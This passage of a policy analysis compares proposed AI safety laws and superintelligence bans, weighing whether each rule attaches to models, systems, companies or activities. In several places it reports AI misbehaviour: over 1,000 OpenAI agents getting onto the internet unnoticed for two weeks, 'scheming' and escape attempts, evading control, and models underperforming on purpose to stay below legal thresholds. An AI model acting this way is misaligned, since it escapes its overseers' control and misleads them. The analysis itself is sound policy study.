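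| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The spending test is close to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested, but a developer must also meet the revenue test. The next table applies three approaches to four invented companies whose annual figures stay the same for three years.

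| Company | SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the trillion model; revenue of $600 million and AI spending of $300 million a year | Heavier duties | Outside the law | Basic duties |
| Trains the trillion model; no revenue and AI spending of $3 billion a year | Basic duties | Covered | Basic duties |
| Builds agents on other companies' models; revenue of $3 billion and AI spending of $2 billion a year | No duties | Unclear | No duties |
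| Trains a small model on the trillion model's outputs for $6 million | No duties | Outside the law | No duties |

The start-up in the second row spends $9 billion in three years and still has only basic duties under the July text. But those duties have more force than in California, because any frontier developer that breaks them can face a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation.

The July text also closes some gaps in SB 53. A developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. A "substantial modification" of a model includes a significant change in how the developer deploys it, such as a new feature, if the change calls for a new risk assessment. The developer could therefore need a new report when it released new tools for the team of agents.

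The text defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it excludes subsidiaries that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it would matter to a developer that had divided its research among subsidiaries. The spending rule is drafted more carefully, and counts money spent on AI development however the company treats it in its accounts.

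The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If small models became more dangerous, Congress would have to change the law.

A verifier would report at least every six months on whether each very large developer was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the July text, a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh that risk. A verifier who expected superintelligence to cure most diseases could therefore accept a considerable chance of disaster. A ban would take that judgement away from the verifier.

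Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, though it would let the government block dangerous models. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas Rep. Jay Obernolte's office had promoted the July version as a uniform national standard. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new bill.

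### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Registered evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would examine both the company and its models. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its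 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The word "imminent" is a particular problem for superintelligence, because a company might be months from losing control of a model and the government still could not act.

### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the approval requirement would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas for regulation in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

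The bill requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, whereas under SB 53 a company can usually release one unless doing so would break its own framework. But this requirement wouldn't by itself stop a company from training a superintelligent model and keeping it for internal use.

### Testing and pacing: the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions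 their models took against third parties, presumably including attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

Advocacy groups had asked for much of this in September. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations called for binding standards set by the government and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They also asked Congress to let states go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) likewise describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections.

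Most unusually, the draft bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, limit the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into developing frontier models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would begin only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

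The table breaks the three bills down by the four parts of a law. The FRONTIER row combines the July tiers with the blocking power in the revised bill.

| Bill | Trigger | Duty-holder | Regulated object | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties as revenue and AI spending rise | Frontier developers, in three tiers | The company's risk management and disclosures; the government can also block dangerous models | At registration and release, during internal use and after incidents |
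| MONITOR Act | An advanced model | The developer | The model | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | The developer | The model, the pace of the company's progress and human oversight of its research | During development, and before internal use or release |

None of the three follows Ball and Ramakrishnan in dropping the model from the trigger. Still, the SAFE draft's limit on growth fits their approach well, because a single model has no growth rate. CAISI would have to compare a company's new models and systems with its earlier ones, and it could count gains from scaffolding as well as from training. But it would have no baseline for a new company that started with someone else's published weights.

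If companies set their own limits and CAISI couldn't reject a generous one, the rule would have the same weakness as SB 53's frameworks.

Even a strict limit on growth would slow development without setting a maximum. If CAISI let the developer of the trillion model double its training compute every year, the company could use 3.8 × 10^27 operations after five years, 32 times as many as now. CAISI might try to set the permitted growth at zero, which would amount to a ban while the limit lasted, but a court could decide that a power to limit growth doesn't include a power to stop it.

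## What do the existing proposals to ban superintelligence attach to?

The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would slow companies without prohibiting superintelligence. In September 2026 lawmakers in the United States and Britain introduced bills that would prohibit it outright. A draft treaty from November 2025 would try to prevent it by stopping large training runs. None of these proposals is law, and they differ a good deal in what a company would have to do to break them.

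### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI.

The introduced text defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. It also qualifies, whatever its other abilities, if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

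An earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. AI that matches people is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and some developers think they may already have it. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it does qualify, Astra would probably have been illegal under the summary's definition.

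Under the introduced text, a prosecutor would have to show that a model did better than people in most domains, which is a much lower threshold than greatly outperforming them at essentially all cognitive tasks. The outcome would also depend heavily on whether the court compared the model with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

The summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited capabilities. This phrase would bring the ban closer to covering the model inside the system. Suppose the chat page built on the trillion-parameter model isn't superintelligent, but a team of a hundred agents running on the same weights would be. If an engineer could write the scaffolding for the team in a week, the developer might already be breaking the law by offering the chat page. Without the phrase, nobody would break this part of the law until someone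 started building the team.

The phrase would stop a company from building every component except the last and then waiting. But, as with SB 1047, a developer would have to predict what other people could do with its model. How easily a model can be modified could also change after release, because it depends on the tools available.

### The precursor traits

Del Schlangen, writing in November 2026 in Reason, a libertarian magazine, gives a detailed account of the bill's second prohibition. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. According to Schlangen and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

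- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

One trait is enough to make a system illegal. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and deployment includes internal use. The prohibition would therefore apply to a developer that never releases its research agents, investors in a start-up with no sales, and a hobbyist who keeps a copy of published weights. By contrast, the AI Act's model rules and SB 53 put no duties on people merely for investing in a developer or holding a copy of a model.

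This prohibition doesn't depend on training compute either, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's weak model with dangerous knowledge of biology could be illegal, and so could the small model that a rival trained for $6 million on the trillion model's outputs. The precursor ban would address Newsom's objection about small but dangerous models, as long as someone found the trait.

Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer might be reckless if its last model could nearly automate AI research and it then trained a much larger one. An engineer with no reason to expect the trait probably wouldn't be reckless.

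*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The sponsors' earlier summary compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also proposes a "corporate death penalty", which generally means forcing a company to dissolve. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the summary. By contrast, the European Commission has no express power to order a company to destroy a model it has built.

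### The pause on advanced AI

The bill's third main part would pause work on advanced AI systems, which a section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. This is the same figure as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a company can check in advance whether a system will reach it. As Stan describes it, the pause would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A Congress that disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to fund it.

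After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it publicly. The charter would attach to the company, while the plans and approvals would concern particular systems. The MONITOR Act would require approval only before release.

The compute figure has the same gaps here as in Europe. The 100-billion-parameter model, trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, would fall outside the pause, and so would a system connecting twelve such models. The precursor ban would still apply if the connected system could, for example, automate AI research.

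### Would the bill outlaw AI already in use?

Schlangen argues that it would. His best evidence is a September press release in which the bill's sponsors stated that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, so by the sponsors' description the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are developing now.

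Schlangen also cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating research, and the word "greatly" doesn't apply there.

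He is probably right about the wording, and two of the other traits make the problem worse. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, and the coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment was already rewriting its own scaffolding in 2025. A court might read the list narrowly, reasoning that a precursor must be something that "could lead to" superintelligence and that a chatbot's trivial lie could not. But few companies would want to rely on that argument with 20 years in prison at stake.

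Schlangen's broader complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is less persuasive, because any law meant to prevent a catastrophe has to apply before it happens.

The sponsors might reply that some of today's AI should not have been built. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that companies admit they don't fully understand the technology and are losing control of it. It describes the attacks on other companies in the summer of 2026, as well as an incident in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The announcement also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their models outpaced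 their safeguards, and accuses all three of failing to back up those promises.

Casar similarly told reporters that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. But he also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Those statements are hard to reconcile with the list of traits, because a model that can plan and run medical research may well be able to do AI research too. Such a product could be outside the pause and still be illegal under the precursor ban.

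Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Others who take the danger seriously did not endorse it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, was open to a temporary pause, even one lasting some years, but opposed a permanent ban by the United States alone. He wrote this in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors had introduced the text. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

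Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493. But Schlangen notes that S. 5493 mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. Casar's skinny bill would therefore need its own definition, and so would the cap on recursive self-improvement that Newsom has proposed for California.

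Cappelletti considered S. 5493 unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans controlled in September. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### A bill that defines superintelligence but doesn't ban it

A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a more cautious bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It also defines artificial superintelligence but doesn't prohibit companies from building it. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the definition includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance.

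The bill's duties apply to developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would therefore cover the developer of the trillion-parameter model but not the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

A covered developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would also have to disclose internal material such as code, training data and model weights, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. SB 53, by comparison, caps fines at $1 million per violation and gives California no power to demand a model's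 weights.

The programme would measure how likely advanced systems are to cause "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", in which an AI hides its real aims from the people in charge of it. Attempts would also be relevant evidence, such as a model trying and failing to escape. Under SB 53, by contrast, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone.

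The definition of superintelligence matters for the later steps in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The programme would also develop options for preventing superintelligence, and Congress would receive a plan for a permanent framework within 360 days, then decide whether to prohibit anything. The evidence for that decision would come only from systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it might miss dangerous abilities in smaller models, whether used alone or together.

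The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and it too will lapse in January unless it passes. Its testing programme has had some influence. A broader proposal from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, contains a programme with the same name in the same department.

### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement that would restrict computation, chips and research. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the restrictions, and people could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

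The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At $2 a chip-hour, a run of that size costs only about $1.1 million. A company could lawfully train a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

It could not train the 200-billion model, which needs 18 times the permitted amount, or the $6 million model, which needs about five times the permitted amount even though it falls below every American compute threshold.

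Inspectors can't see a training run from outside a building, so the draft relies on tracking chips. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to carry out 10^24 operations. A company that kept its chips in unmonitored groups of that size could still train small models, but it would struggle to train a prohibited one unless it could make many groups work together.

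The draft's third restriction would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this restriction, more efficient methods would let companies build ever more capable models within the limit on computation.

*Why a research ban?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, defends this kind of restriction. The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the same institute. The page gives the example of a 2017 paper that described the algorithm that made today's language models practical to train. It argues that if a later discovery let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would need far more intrusive measures to prevent superintelligence, and those measures would fail sooner.

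The argument follows if superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. But a research ban would regulate knowledge, and it would be hard to draft. A method that makes training cheaper also helps a hospital train a small model to read scans. Someone would have to decide which papers to prohibit, perhaps before they were written.

A treaty binds governments, so each country would have to pass its own laws to bind companies and researchers. A treaty would help with state laboratories, because the government itself would have promised not to exceed the limit. But it needs political support that doesn't yet exist. Roll Call reports that in September 2026 President Trump again told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

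### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill and is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

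The British definition, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers a system that could seriously harm British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It doesn't compare AI with human intelligence. It resembles the second half of the American definition, on disempowering humanity, but requires only a threat to one country's security.

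The difference could matter for specialised systems. A team of agents that was excellent at hacking but poor at most other work might meet the British definition if it could disable the government bodies responsible for stopping it. A system that surpassed every scientist but couldn't get around the authorities would be lawful under the British definition, though it would meet the first half of the American definition.

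The British test would also be hard to apply before a disaster. A developer can compare a model's exam results with those of people, but it can't safely let the model try to defeat a government, so a court would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the system could break into protected networks or avoid shutdown in a simulation.

The bill would also restrict and monitor precursors to superintelligence. It would create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban on developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems.

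The bill has little chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a member of Parliament without government sponsorship. Such bills get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support, and Pinsent Masons notes that they very rarely pass.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is the best-known call for a ban and is much less specific. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

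The statement doesn't specify whether the prohibition should apply to models, systems or companies, when a project becomes unlawful, or who should enforce the rule. This made it easier for people with different views on those questions to sign, but a legislator would have to answer them all. The statement does include a condition for lifting the prohibition, whereas the ban on superintelligence in S. 5493 is permanent.

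### Defining the outcome or restricting the steps

The Statement on Superintelligence and the main definitions in the American and British bills describe an outcome, a machine that is too capable or too powerful. The draft treaty mainly restricts steps towards that outcome. S. 5493 does both, and the British bill also regulates precursors.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban can't depend on whether a system leads to human extinction, because the law has to act before the harm. It recommends sharp thresholds, citing nuclear treaties, which it says succeeded by banning concrete precursors. The two bills avoid the most obvious form of this mistake because they can make a system illegal for its capabilities before it has done anything, but someone still has to establish what those capabilities are.

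The same is true of the precursor traits in S. 5493. Deception and the ability to automate research are capabilities, which a developer can confirm only by testing an existing system. Computation and chips are closer to the concrete precursors in a nuclear treaty, because inspectors can count them before anyone has built the finished system.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty-holder | Regulated object | Moment | Outcome or steps |
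|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493, ban on superintelligence | Beating humans in most domains, or the ability to destroy or disempower humanity | Any person or company | The system | Development and deployment | Outcome |
| S. 5493, precursor ban | Any one of six traits | Any person or company, including funders and holders of a copy | The system | Development, possession, funding, and internal or external deployment | Steps, defined by capability |
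| S. 5493, pause | Training with at least 10^25 operations | Developers of advanced AI | Work on advanced systems | From enactment until the new department is ready | Steps, defined by computation |
| S. 2938 | Training above 10^26 operations | The developer | The system, through testing and disclosure | When the testing programme begins | No ban, but a plan that could lead to one |
| Draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, large chip clusters, or dangerous research | Governments, which would then bind companies and researchers | Training runs, chips and research | Before and during training or research | Steps, defined mainly by computation |
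| British bill | The ability to damage national security by overcoming human authorities | People and companies that develop such systems | The system and its precursors | From development | Outcome, with some steps |
| Statement on Superintelligence | None specified | None specified | The development of superintelligence | Development | Outcome |

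## What does each way of attaching a ban gain and lose?

S. 5493 and the draft treaty each combine several kinds of restriction, which makes it hard to see what each kind would achieve alone. The five clauses below separate these restrictions. They are illustrations, much shorter than a real statute would be. In all of them, the "capability line" means performing far better than leading human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, on tests that a regulator has published.

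| Clause | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Model | No person may train or hold an AI model above the capability line. |
| System | No person may build or run an AI system above the capability line, whoever trained the models in it. |
| Company | No company may pursue superintelligence without a licence. |
| Activity | No person may train an AI model beyond a total of 10^27 operations, counting all earlier training by anyone, or conduct AI research in which no human chooses or approves the experiments. |
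| Combined | No person may knowingly or recklessly train, hold, build or run an AI model or system above the capability line. No person may carry out the activities in the activity clause, whatever the result can do. |

Six questions help to compare them:

- Can a developer know beforehand that the clause forbids an act?
- Does the clause apply before the danger exists?
- Does it cover a capability that appears only in the assembled system?
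- Can companies avoid it by splitting the work among themselves?
- How much harmless work does it stop?
- Can a prosecutor prove a breach?

The answer to the last question depends on what the clause prohibits. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national AI rules, a ban on a capability requires someone to evaluate the AI in advance, a ban on a use requires the authorities to police conduct, and a ban on a harmful outcome requires incident reports and liability rules. The model and system clauses would therefore need a testing programme from the day they took effect.

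Two situations show how the clauses differ. In one, a large company trains a successor to its trillion-parameter model, with 5 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^12) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

It uses the model only for research and never releases it. In the other, a small outside team downloads the twelve open-weight models from the earlier example, each trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and connects them as agents. Both cases assume that the result, the company's model or the team's system, is above the capability line. That is a big assumption for the team's system, but it shows what a clause would fail to cover.

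| Clause | Known beforehand? | Before the danger? | Assembled systems? | Avoidable by splitting? | Harmless work stopped | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rarely | No | Mostly not | Yes, by spreading abilities over several models | Little, except near the line | Hard |
| System | Rarely | No | Yes | Only partly | Little, except near the line | Hard |
| Company | Yes, if the law defines "pursue" | Yes | Yes, within a company | Yes, among unrelated firms | Depends on who gets a licence | Moderate |
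| Activity | Yes for compute, less so for automated research | Yes | No | Hard for training | All training above the cap and all fully automated AI research | Easiest for compute |
| Combined | Yes for the listed activities | Usually | Yes | Hard | The most | Easiest for compute, hard for capability |

### Fair notice and state of mind

S. 5493 would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, so American courts would read its definitions closely. Under the Constitution, a criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it forbids. It must also give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court considers the second requirement more important, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025). A court can refuse to enforce a law that fails either one.

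Such challenges are hard to win. Courts presume that an act of Congress is valid, read unclear wording narrowly where they can, and accept that any law will have some borderline cases. But in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk" of injury to others. S. 5493 has a similar weakness where it defines a precursor as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, although its list of six traits gives courts more specific guidance.

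A drug case that the Congressional Research Service describes is a closer parallel to the capability line. The law banned distributing substances "substantially similar" to controlled drugs. A court found it too vague to apply to the defendants because scientists disagreed about whether their substance was chemically analogous to a controlled one. If experts disagreed about whether a model greatly outperformed humans, its developer could also argue that the ban was too vague to apply.

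To reduce this problem, a law that defines a crime by capability should specify the tests, the scores and the people whose performance the system is compared with. But a developer that knows the tests can train its model to score just below the threshold, so the law would also have to prohibit deliberate underperformance.

Prosecutors may also have to prove what the developer knew. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant's rifle contained parts that let it fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. He said he didn't know it could fire that way. The statute didn't mention knowledge, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made the gun illegal. The Court gave weight to the long tradition of lawful gun ownership and to the possible ten-year sentence.

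The Court distinguished rifles from hand grenades and narcotics, whose owners should expect strict regulation. A company spending more than a billion dollars on one training run looks more like the owner of a grenade than a hobbyist with downloaded weights does, who is closer to the owner of a rifle. Lower courts soon disagreed about how far the ruling extended, even among weapons, according to Keeney's Justice Department memorandum to federal prosecutors, *Application of Staples v. United States* (1996).

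Congress can avoid this uncertainty by specifying the state of mind a violation requires. If it required knowledge, a company could reduce its legal risk by never testing its model. The combined clause therefore also covers recklessness, as S. 5493 does, and a real statute should add a separate duty to test.

Courts also demand less precision from civil laws than from criminal ones. Congress could let a regulator order a company to stop work under a fairly broad capability test, and reserve prison for people who knowingly ignored the order or exceeded a compute cap.

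### A ban on models

The case for the model clause is that a thief would steal the weights, and anyone who has the weights can add new scaffolding. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, took a similar approach to reporting duties. LawAI explains that the order's definition covered a model with dangerous abilities even if the developer gave users a version with safeguards. LawAI also points out that a capability test stays useful when better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute.

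The clause could give developers notice before training by prohibiting them from training any model they should expect to pass the line. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 used this approach to define which models it covered, including any that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Caputo notes that developers can roughly forecast a model's performance from its compute and data, but that models occasionally show abilities nobody predicted.

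The clause would apply to the large company even though the company never releases its model, because the clause prohibits holding the model as well as training it. But the company could breach the clause only once the dangerous model existed. A prosecutor would then need access to the weights, as well as tests that a court trusted.

The outside team would break no law, because each of its models is below the line and the clause doesn't cover how they work together. Legislators could require tests of each model with the best available scaffolding, as the EU's Code of Practice does. That would help with a hundred copies of one model, but nobody could test every combination of published models.

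### A ban on systems

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the best argument for considering more than the weights, although they don't propose a ban on systems. They argue that safety often depends on the systems and processes around a model, and that calling safety a property of the model may not be helpful. If they are right, the same weights can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, and a ban on the weights would prohibit both products.

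The system clause would cover both the large company and the outside team, even though the team had trained nothing. It would also leave people free to publish and study models that are harmless on their own.

Its main difficulty is testing, because the team might not know what its agents could do until it ran them, and running them could be the offence. An exception for testing would solve this but would also let the large company run a superintelligent system for months by calling it an evaluation. The law could instead require developers to test smaller versions first, with fewer copies or tools, and to stop when the results approached the ban's threshold. Even then, a capability might appear suddenly when the developer connected all the copies and tools.

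Companies could also stop short of assembling a banned system themselves. One might supply the weights and another the scaffolding, while a third company abroad put them together. American gun law deals with a similar problem by defining "machine gun" to include any weapon that can be "readily" restored to automatic fire. A system clause could likewise cover parts that are easy to assemble into a banned system, and prohibit companies from knowingly helping others assemble them.

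A violation would be harder to prove than one involving a gun, because the team could delete its scaffolding in seconds and keep twelve lawful models. Unless the law required the team to keep records, a prosecutor might not be able to rebuild the system and show what it could do.

### A licence for companies

Under the company clause, nobody would have to decide where one model ends and another begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan show why it is useful to regulate the company, though they don't propose prohibiting superintelligence. Their example is a developer that uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. The danger depends partly on the model and partly on the company's staff, trading strategies and other AI. A regulator that licensed the company could examine all of these.

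The clause could also apply very early, since a company that hired researchers to build superintelligence would need a licence before it trained anything. Prosecutors could use its budgets, plans, messages to investors and staff testimony as evidence, without having to test a model.

The ban's scope then depends on the meaning of "pursue". If the word requires an intention to build superintelligence, the large company can call its project a scientific assistant. If it covers any work that might contribute to superintelligence, a university may need a licence to study more efficient training. Legislators could add an objective test, such as presuming that a company is pursuing superintelligence if it plans to spend more than a set amount on general-purpose AI.

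The clause would probably not cover the outside team, because the team may not be a company, spends little, and may not be trying to build superintelligence. The clause would also not cover several unrelated firms that each contributed a part without sharing that goal.

A licensing rule bans superintelligence only while the regulator refuses to grant licences. A licensing law that stated no conditions would let the regulator decide whether to allow superintelligence, much as SB 1047 would have left courts to decide which risks were unreasonable. To make the ban last, legislators would have to specify what an applicant must prove, or prohibit all licences until they changed the law.

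### A ban on activities

Supporters of the activity clause want to stop a project before anyone has to argue about what it has produced. The large company plans to use 1.2 × 10^27 operations, so it knows before it starts that the training run would be illegal. Inspectors could prove the breach with chip records and training logs. The company couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model was less capable than feared.

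Like any compute threshold, the cap would also cover harmless models above it and miss dangerous ones below it. For example, it would miss an equally capable model that the company found a way to train with 9 × 10^26 operations. The outside team does no training, so it could also proceed unless its agents were doing AI research without human direction.

Splitting the training among firms wouldn't do much to get around the cap, because the cap counts all earlier training. If one firm trained a model with 6 × 10^26 operations and published its weights, another could add only 4 × 10^26 before reaching the cap. But the second firm would need to know the first one's total, so the law should require anyone who publishes weights to publish that figure too.

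A company could also divide a secret training run among many small groups of chips. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would make this harder by limiting unmonitored groups to 16 H100 chips. Running at half its peak speed, one such group would need about 4,000 years to reach 10^27 operations, and a thousand groups working together perfectly would need about four years. But those thousand groups could reach the treaty's much lower training cap of 10^24 operations in a day and a half, so inspectors would also have to look for groups working together.

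The part of the clause on automated research is less precise. A company could have an employee approve a thousand experiments a day with one click each. Legislators could require the employee to understand each experiment, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving that the employee hadn't.

Any list of activities also becomes outdated. This happened to the 1990s export controls that Andreessen Horowitz cited against SB 1047. According to LawAI, the Clinton administration repeatedly had to revise their limit on computer speed, and the metric itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. A ban on machine learning alone could also, according to the draft treaty's notes, encourage researchers to invent other kinds of AI that the ban didn't cover. The treaty therefore defines AI broadly, though by the notes' own account the definition may be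 too broad and should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers.

### A capability ban backed by activity limits

The combined clause would stop the large company at the compute cap. If the company found a way to stay below the cap, the capability ban would still apply to the finished model. The ban would also apply to the outside team if the team knew its system was above the line, or was reckless about whether it was.

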